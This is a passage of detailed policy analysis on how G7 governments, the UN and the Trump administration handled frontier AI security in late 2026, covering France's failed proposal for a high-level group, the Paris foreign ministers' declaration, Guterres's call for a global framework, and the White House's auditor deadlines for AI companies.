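The chair's statement of 20 October listed the option of a high-level group that would assess the security of the most advanced models and exchange information about risks and incidents. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had sought the other G7 governments' commitment to the group at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. On 4 November, five days before Rubio landed, she told a French Senate hearing that the attempt had failed because the United States preferred its own approach, according to *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Κουνέλη, 2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico. Washington was not willing, for now, to issue a joint statement with the other six, and had asked France to wait for the results of an American evaluation.

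Her testimony settles why the October text was only a chair's statement: the United States had refused a joint one.

A White House official said the French had proposed a body without clearly defined responsibilities, and that the administration feared it would create needless bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

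The complaint about responsibilities had some basis, since the October statement mentioned the group without giving it a mandate. But Le Hénanff had described the group more specifically, and a government that liked the idea could have asked for a tighter mandate instead of refusing. The American task force is also a poor substitute for the group in one of its two jobs. It can collect incident reports from American companies, but the French or Japanese authorities will hear of them only if American officials decide to pass them on.

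It is unclear which American evaluation Le Hénanff meant. The request to wait was an ordinary delay if she meant a review with a fixed end, but France could wait indefinitely if she meant the continuing testing of new models. She proposed resuming the talks in December and said that France would meanwhile go ahead with other Europeans.

### The AI session and Barrot's call

In its preview of the Paris meeting, the German Federal Foreign Office listed the "opportunities and risks" of AI as one of three urgent global issues, alongside Ukraine and the Middle East. The ministers had discussed AI by the afternoon of 10 November, when their host, the French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, said publicly that it required new coordination involving foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026).

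Barrot was reviving Le Hénanff's project with a different set of ministers, less than a week after she had reported its failure. A reasonable argument for the move is that technical experts can establish that someone used a model to break into a power company, but foreign ministries usually lead in deciding whether to blame another government publicly, and in warning it or coordinating sanctions. Access to models is also a diplomatic question, as the allies found in June.

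The argument against creating another body is that foreign ministries have few people who can judge a model's abilities. The foreign ministers also already have the Ise-Shima Cyber Group. Widening that group's task would be cheaper than creating a new body, and harder for the White House to dismiss as bureaucracy. Barrot's remarks did not rule out either option. He described the coordination as something the G7 needed, which suggests that his colleagues had not agreed to it.

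### Where the other governments stood

More than six weeks before Rubio's post, Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, had already taken a position that was hard to reconcile with Rubio's. At the United Nations in late September, he criticised AI companies' voluntary commitments, asked for better testing of models before their release and said that security flaws must be reported, according to ntv's *Wadephul warnt bei UN-Auftritt vor KI-Risiken* (2026). Three days after ntv's report, Trump signed a voluntary commitment of this kind, the White House Accord. Wadephul also made his case at the UN, where Washington least wanted AI safeguards discussed. His government nevertheless did not sign the Paris Call, whose signatories ask for much of what he wanted.

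Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that after Macron's meeting on 9 November, Britain wanted to take international norms on AI to the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The G20 includes China, so norms agreed there would reach developers that the G7 cannot. But the United States is also a member, and the G20 works by consensus, so a British proposal could meet the objection that stopped the French one. It would also need the agreement of China and Russia.

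Canada had signed the Paris Call on the meeting's first day, and on this subject it was closer to France than to its neighbour.

Japan's most pressing digital threat was North Korea. The ministers evidently promised on the first day to cooperate over North Korean cyberattacks, since the Japanese news report *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026) came out shortly after 1 a.m. Paris time on 10 November. In the declaration, they repeated their concern about North Korean cybercrime and cryptocurrency theft. They also urged Pyongyang to immediately resolve the question of the Japanese citizens it abducted decades ago, a longstanding Japanese demand. North Korea is one reason foreign ministers might care about frontier models. It already steals money by hacking, and a model that finds software flaws would help it steal more.

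In the joint declaration, the ministers also welcomed the current projects of the Tallinn Mechanism, which Italy chairs. Donor countries use the mechanism to help protect Ukraine's civilian computer networks.

The seven ministers and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs issued the declaration. The guest governments did not join it, so its passage on AI does not commit them. They include South Korea, which has a substantial AI industry. Brazil and South Korea did join the G7 in a network of ports to combat drug smuggling, one of the meeting's practical results.

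### A joint declaration after all

French officials had signalled before the meeting that there would be no joint communiqué. At about 4:20 a.m. Paris time on 11 November, however, *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026) appeared in Japan. Later that day the French, German and British foreign ministries published the full English text of the statement in the name of all seven countries and the High Representative.

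The ministers issued a joint declaration that was effectively a communiqué, although France had told reporters not to expect one. It covers 17 subjects, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *G7外相がパリで共同宣言* (2026), an article from a small Japanese news site that translated the English text. Eight are countries or regions, including Ukraine and Venezuela, and nine are themes, including food security, organised crime, satellites, frontier models and critical minerals.

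The French forecast may have been a precaution, since a host that promises a text and fails to get one looks weak. Or the governments may have settled their differences late. Small discrepancies between the published copies fit the second explanation, since the ministries seem to have worked from slightly different drafts. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) requires that negotiations on "the future security of Europe" include the Europeans. France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) has the same wording on Europe. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026) has "the future security in Europe" and uses the American spelling "neighbors".

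Much of the declaration is in the past tense. The ministers "reaffirmed", "condemned", "discussed" and "took stock". Governments can accept such sentences more easily because they are mostly agreeing to a record of the meeting. Firm decisions are rarer, but they include giving Ukraine more help with energy for the winter.

The declaration's length probably also helped the ministers agree. It covered 17 subjects, so every government could find sentences it wanted. Rubio got support for the "US-led efforts" to make peace in Ukraine and a sentence on the importance of the US military's work in the Strait of Hormuz. Britain got its allies to recognise its finding that Iran was involved in an incident at the Fairford air base in September. A minister with gains like these has less reason to hold up the declaration over a few lines on AI.

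### The passage on frontier models

Nihon Jiji Shimbun gives the fullest account of those lines. It paraphrases them in Japanese, so it is more reliable for their meaning than for their exact wording. Its paraphrase of the passages on Ukraine and Iran follows the English closely, which is a good reason to trust its paraphrase of the lines on AI.

The ministers began by recognising that frontier models offer scientific and economic opportunities. This is the part closest to Rubio's position, but it does not rank opportunity above security, and every G7 text on AI since May has included something similar.

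The foreign ministers then warned that malicious actors, both state and non-state, could misuse the models for cyberattacks and crime, or to acquire or improve chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. The digital ministers' May declaration had covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The foreign ministers added nuclear weapons and explosives, and explicitly mentioned hostile states.

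Using AI to acquire a weapon and using it to improve one are different dangers. A small group with no laboratory experience might use a model to make a weapon it could not otherwise make, and a developer can reduce that danger by training the model to refuse. A state that already has a weapons programme has its own scientists and may be able to run an open model with the refusals removed. Safeguards inside a commercial product do much less to stop such a state, so export controls, intelligence and sanctions matter more. Foreign ministries understand these tools, and the United States already uses all of them.

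The ministers did not name any of the states they had in mind. Nihon Jiji Shimbun found that the declaration named China only twice, over its support for Russia and its activities east of Taiwan. The omission is surprising because the Trump administration justifies its whole AI policy by the race with China. The allies may have resisted naming China, or Rubio may have preferred to focus on Ukraine and Taiwan. Naming China as a likely culprit would also have been awkward after Trump agreed in September to a channel with Beijing for AI incidents.

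Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) reported a further clause, in which the ministers stressed the need to strengthen security in the governance of AI. The Turkish word *güvenlik* can mean either "security" or "safety", and the difference matters because the G7 digital ministers had dropped "safe" from their usual formula in May. The administration rejects global governance of AI, but the word "governance" does not commit anyone to an international authority, since a company can govern its models through its own board, as the White House Accord requires.

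The ministers ended by promising to continue their discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. The process was convenient because Washington already accepted it and its name pleases Japan. It suits only half of the problem the ministers had described, because developers can report on how they look for cyber and weapons risks in their own models, but hostile intelligence services will not submit reports.

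### What the ministers left out

The foreign ministers' passage can be compared with the three other recent texts on the same subject:

| Text | US accepted it | Dangers named | What was to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ministers' declaration, 29 May | Yes | Design flaws and security holes; cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological misuse | Talks on making risk assessments comparable |
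| French chair's statement, 20 October | No | Similar misuse, plus unintended behaviour and loss of human control | Coordination on risks and incidents, possibly through a high-level group |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | Misuse, including nuclear; growing autonomy; misalignment; loss of control | A common evaluation framework and a public repository |
| Foreign ministers' declaration, 11 November | Yes | Cyberattacks and crime; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive misuse, by states and others | Further discussion |

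The two texts without American consent warn of losing control of AI. The May declaration, which the United States accepted, does not, and neither does the November passage as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes it. But the White House Accord, which Trump signed himself, already covers models that behave in unintended ways, so these omissions do not show that Washington refuses to admit the danger. Rubio could have accepted a sentence about such behavior without going beyond the president's own position.

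There are at least two better explanations. Foreign ministers deal with other governments and with armed or criminal groups, so they would naturally focus on people who misuse models and leave misbehaving models to technical officials. The administration may also object less to the warning that models themselves may be dangerous than to the way it strengthens the case for outside inspection of American companies. If the danger is hostile actors, the United States can respond with the secrecy and export controls it already has.

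Referring the matter to the Hiroshima process still left officials a way to raise the second danger, loss of control. The process's code of conduct already lists models copying themselves or training other models among the risks developers should consider. Officials can cite that code, which the United States accepted in 2023, though under a different president.

### The United Nations in the declaration

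Rubio's other subject comes first among the nine themes, under the heading of UN reform and more efficient humanitarian aid. Frontier models come eighth, though the order need not be a ranking. Pairing reform with efficiency fits the American complaint about waste, Guterres's programme of cuts and France's wish for reform, so the United States, Guterres and France could all support such a heading without agreeing on what a reformed UN should do.

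The ministers relied on the UN in much of the rest of the text. They called on all UN members to enforce the sanctions on Iran that were reinstated in September 2025, and told Tehran to resume full cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. They demanded that the Houthis in Yemen free 70 UN employees. They wanted Security Council resolution 2803 on Gaza, which the United States had drafted, to be implemented quickly, and warned that southern Lebanon would need new security arrangements once the UN force's mandate there ended in December.

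All of this fits the "back to basics" UN that the administration says it wants. It also shows how much the United States still needs the UN. Sanctions on Iran work better when they rest on a Security Council resolution, because more countries are then legally required to apply them.

The declaration also exposes a weakness in the American idea of accountability. The ministers urged all countries to respect their obligations under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and repeated that a 2016 ruling against China under that treaty was final and legally binding. The United States has never ratified the convention, so a Chinese diplomat could fairly ask why China should answer to a tribunal under it. American officials reply that the United States follows most of the convention's rules as customary law. That is largely true, but it leaves the United States to judge its own compliance, which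 is what Rubio objects to in the UN.

### Whose language prevailed

Nihon Jiji Shimbun lists the AI heading as "frontier models", and explains in brackets that these are the most advanced kind of AI. The news site appears to have added the explanation for its readers. If so, the negotiators had chosen a heading that contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "super intelligence". Everyone could accept the term because the French chair had used it in October and the White House Accord applies to the same systems. It also avoids confusion between the two meanings of superintelligence. "AI" remains in the name of the Hiroshima process, which predates Trump's order on the new name.

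Rubio's phrase "innovation-first" also seems to have been left out. The closest the Japanese account comes is a mention of scientific and economic opportunities, which is weaker than the "pro-innovation approach" the digital ministers had endorsed in May. The ministers listed frontier models among threats such as hybrid attacks, organised crime and damage to satellites. The passage reads like a security text, which is what France had wanted all year.

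The United States did much better on what the governments would do. The passage commits them only to keep talking. The leaders at Évian had given tasks to three groups of officials, but the foreign ministers set no date and created no group. Barrot's coordination does not appear in the Japanese account of the text.

Other parts of the same declaration show that Washington does not object to such arrangements in general. On satellites, the ministers encouraged cooperation on sharing incident information and practising recovery, which is close to what Le Hénanff had wanted for AI. They also launched the network of ports and confirmed the importance of a G7 platform for coordinating responses to economic coercion. Washington accepted these measures despite the bureaucracy involved, which suggests that bureaucracy was not its only concern about AI.

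The administration could answer that each of these has a narrow purpose. Port authorities can recognize a drug shipment and satellite operators can recognize a failed ground station, but governments have not agreed on what counts as an AI incident. That is a real difficulty, but a group of experts would have made it one of the first problems they tried to solve. The more important difference is probably commercial, because a G7 group that examined frontier models and incidents would spend much of its time on American companies.

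## What the United States and the United Nations did next, to early December 2026

On 19 November, eight days after the G7 foreign ministers published their declaration, Trump gave his own view of AI to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), who were meeting in Shenzhen, China. APEC has 21 members, including China and three G7 countries (the United States, Canada and Japan). Over the next two weeks, Guterres asked for a global framework on AI risks, and the White House set dates for the safeguards that six companies had accepted in September.

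### A disputed word in Shenzhen

Trump told the APEC leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he then said the United States opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP story, quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "any form of robust regulation", which IANS took from the White House press pool, a small group of reporters who share their notes with the rest. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also has "robust".

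If Trump said "globalist", he was repeating the objection to foreign control that he had made at the UN in September, and Congress could still write a strict American law without contradicting him. If he said "robust", he was opposing a strict American law too, which would be hard to reconcile with his remark earlier that month that he didn't mind guardrails. "Globalist" seems more likely, because he had already used the word about AI and because "any form of robust regulation" is an odd phrase. The outlets that printed "robust" may all have relied on the same pool reporter. In both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", which is broad enough to worry regulators in any country. Neither version rules out sharing incident reports, as France had asked, because exchanging information is not regulation.

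The speech changed no policy by itself. According to IANS, the pool's excerpts did not mention a new executive order, a bill or a rule that Trump meant to withdraw.

His government had acted a few days earlier, however, when it moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers, Business Standard reported. A Chinese developer that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country's data centre, and Washington wanted to limit such rentals. The move is AI regulation with effects far outside the United States. An ally could fairly conclude that the administration objects much more to international rules for American companies than to American rules for everyone else. Officials would answer that the chips are American technology and that controlling exports is an ordinary national power. That is true, but data centre operators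 abroad could still lose business.

Xi Jinping took the opposite position in Shenzhen and wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also praised AI as an engine of "innovation-driven growth" and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation, some of it on digital technology. His statements and the offer don't show how carefully Chinese developers test their models. But under the Action Plan, American diplomats were supposed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and in Shenzhen it was Xi, not Trump, who called for cooperation on safety.

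### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

On 23 November Guterres spoke at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked UN members to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks that would include every country, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. He suggested governments could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

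Much of Guterres's proposal was already in the Paris Call, which six states had signed two weeks earlier. He added a deadline and wanted all 193 UN members to take part.

Many of those members are more immediately concerned with getting the technology at all. Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which included a request for more investment in AI capacity in the global South. An innovation-first diplomat could have worked with that request, because the American export programme exists to sell chips and services to countries that lack them.

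Guterres took his argument to the Security Council the next day. He called for common minimum standards for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also demanded accountability from AI developers, many of them American. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he told the Council, and he argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. Rubio had also asked for accountability two weeks earlier, but at the United Nations, by which he almost certainly meant that UN officials should answer to the states that pay them.

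Guterres's examples would require very different things of Washington. In aviation, a UN agency sets common standards, but national authorities certify the aircraft, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes so that airlines everywhere can use it. The United States has kept control of Boeing under that system for some eighty years. Nuclear energy is subject to international inspection, which the Trump administration would find much harder to accept for a company like OpenAI. A framework on the aviation model would therefore have a better chance, although Guterres was allowing a year for it, and governments developed the aircraft rules over decades and after many accidents.

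Neither Al Jazeera's article nor Xinhua's report from Barbados includes an American reply. The United States had already rejected international controls on AI at a Security Council meeting in September, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged governments to write rules together within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

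Recent experience also gives reason to doubt that the deadline will be met. The week before the Council met, about 100 countries tried and failed in Geneva to open negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which Guterres has sought for years, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Council had more success with a smaller step, a new informal group of experts on technology and security that first met on 18 November. The United States has a permanent seat on the Council, so its diplomats can discuss frontier models there without accepting a new institution.

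### UN reform after Paris

Guterres and Rubio both wanted to reform the UN, but for nearly opposite reasons. In Bridgetown, Guterres complained that the institutions of global governance, including the financial and trade systems as well as the UN, still "correspond to the reality of the world in 1945". People who make that complaint usually want more seats and votes for countries that were colonies then. The Trump administration wants the UN to have fewer tasks and lower costs. France is awkwardly placed between them because it wants a stronger UN but owes its permanent seat on the Security Council to the 1945 settlement.

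Rubio's post did not name a reform that would persuade Washington to pay its arrears, so the UN's managers could not use it to plan. They were likely to learn more from several events around the turn of the year. The General Assembly usually adopts the next year's regular budget in the last days of December, and the American withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect at the end of December. The Security Council had still not chosen Guterres's successor on 23 November, less than six weeks before the new Secretary-General was due to take office.

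The choice of the next Secretary-General matters to both halves of Rubio's post. Guterres said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". He will not be involved in meeting the deadline he set, and the United States can veto any candidate who seems too eager to adopt it.

### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord of September asked companies for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but set no dates. On 3 December Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories and agreed on some dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House published the dates that evening on one of its X accounts.

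By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The order of these steps is a little strange, because the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for having any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so at its first meeting it will probably hear about plans and appointments rather than findings. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own internal standards, so six companies could pass audits against six different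 sets.

Still, these are the Accord's first deadlines, and they are soon. They also put it ahead of Macron's Paris Call in one respect, since the Call's signatories set no deadlines. Only OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Call and accepted the American dates. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX accepted the dates without signing the Call, while Mistral and Cohere signed the Call and have no hiring deadline.

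The wording was more surprising than the dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are to monitor "the alignment of models" and make sure that models do not get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". This responds to the summer's hacking incidents and plainly acknowledges that a model may do something its developer did not intend. That danger seems to be missing from the foreign ministers' declaration, but three weeks after Paris the White House was willing to name it in public, in an arrangement that the United States ran itself.

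Officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". An ally whose banks depend on the same encryption would want to see the evidence. France had hoped governments would exchange this sort of information through a G7 group.

### Whether audits fit an innovation-first policy

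There is a straightforward case that they fit, since the companies volunteered, no regulator has to approve the auditor's report before a model goes on sale, and a bad finding does not by itself stop a release. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the Accord "nonbinding" when it reported the deadlines. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) had already reported in June that the administration was relying on voluntary cooperation from developers instead of mandatory safety requirements.

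The developers had their own reasons to go along. In May, people at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House on new models, partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). On this view, an audit is an easy way to keep regulators out. It may also help AI spread, because a hospital that doubts a developer's safety claims may believe an auditor's.

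The opposing case is that the Trump administration no longer puts speed before everything else. Axios described Trump's first year as one of "systematically dismantling" Biden's efforts on AI safety. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* called his decision to regulate the industry in some form a departure, since the 2025 Action Plan had put few guardrails on companies such as OpenAI. By December his officials were agreeing on dates with the same companies for safety teams, auditors and board reviews. Preparing evidence for auditors takes engineers away from building the next model, so a government that asks for it has accepted some delay, however small, for the sake of safety.

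"Voluntary" may also understate the companies' obligations. They were free to refuse, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against a business that deceives consumers, and it could have grounds to do so if a company made a public safety promise it never meant to keep. It is unclear whether the current commission would bring such a case against Trump's partners.

The administration may not have a single view. *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials were split into three camps in the spring. David Sacks favoured innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Claude Mythos because he feared that foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent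 wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Voluntary audits are closest to what Wiles and Bessent wanted, and Sacks could support them because they leave the companies in charge. Stephen Miller has since replaced Wiles, so this balance may not last.

The first reading better fits the commitments as they stood in early December, because nothing in them can delay a model that a company wants to release. The second better describes how the policy was changing, since Trump was calling AI danger a hoax as recently as mid-September. A good test will come when an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a launch. If the company waits and the White House supports it, the audits will have changed the policy.

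Congress could also settle the question. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, asking for "real accountability at the frontier", a phrase Rubio had used about a different target. Trahan wanted the largest AI companies to submit to third-party audits that federal and state regulators could enforce. Such audits would clearly put a condition on an innovation-first policy. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass.

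### France's request and the American presidency of the G7

Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, had proposed returning to the high-level group in December, and Barrot had asked for coordination involving foreign ministers. The American timetable helped neither of them, because the companies' deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December, is also the last day of the French presidency. France could not expect to use the auditors' findings while it was still writing the first drafts.

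The audit findings may not reach the allies. Under the Accord they go to a company's own board, and Reuters mentioned no role for foreign governments in its account of the December meeting. France or Japan could ask the companies directly, as Macron did with Anthropic in June. A small G7 agreement to exchange audit summaries would be more dependable. Washington would have difficulty calling it bureaucracy, because the auditors will be doing the work anyway.

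The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027. The Paris declaration leaves it free to decide how to handle AI, since the ministers promised further discussion but set no date and named no group to hold it. The themes of the American G20 presidency in 2026, lighter regulation and new technologies, give some idea of what the administration might prefer. It could propose a G7 text on exports and growth and leave frontier security to its own task force. The other six members could still raise frontier security, but would need American consent for a joint text.

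Washington could instead offer the Accord as a model and ask every member to get its developers to hire auditors. This would give Trump international recognition for his scheme and the allies a safeguard that most of them already support. Germany's foreign minister has criticised voluntary commitments and would probably want more. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere might complain about the cost. But the proposal would need no international regulator, and by the end of January the American companies should be able to report whether they met their own deadlines. Burnham will be promoting his own plan at the G20 the same year, so a G7 text on audits would also give Washington a position for those talks.
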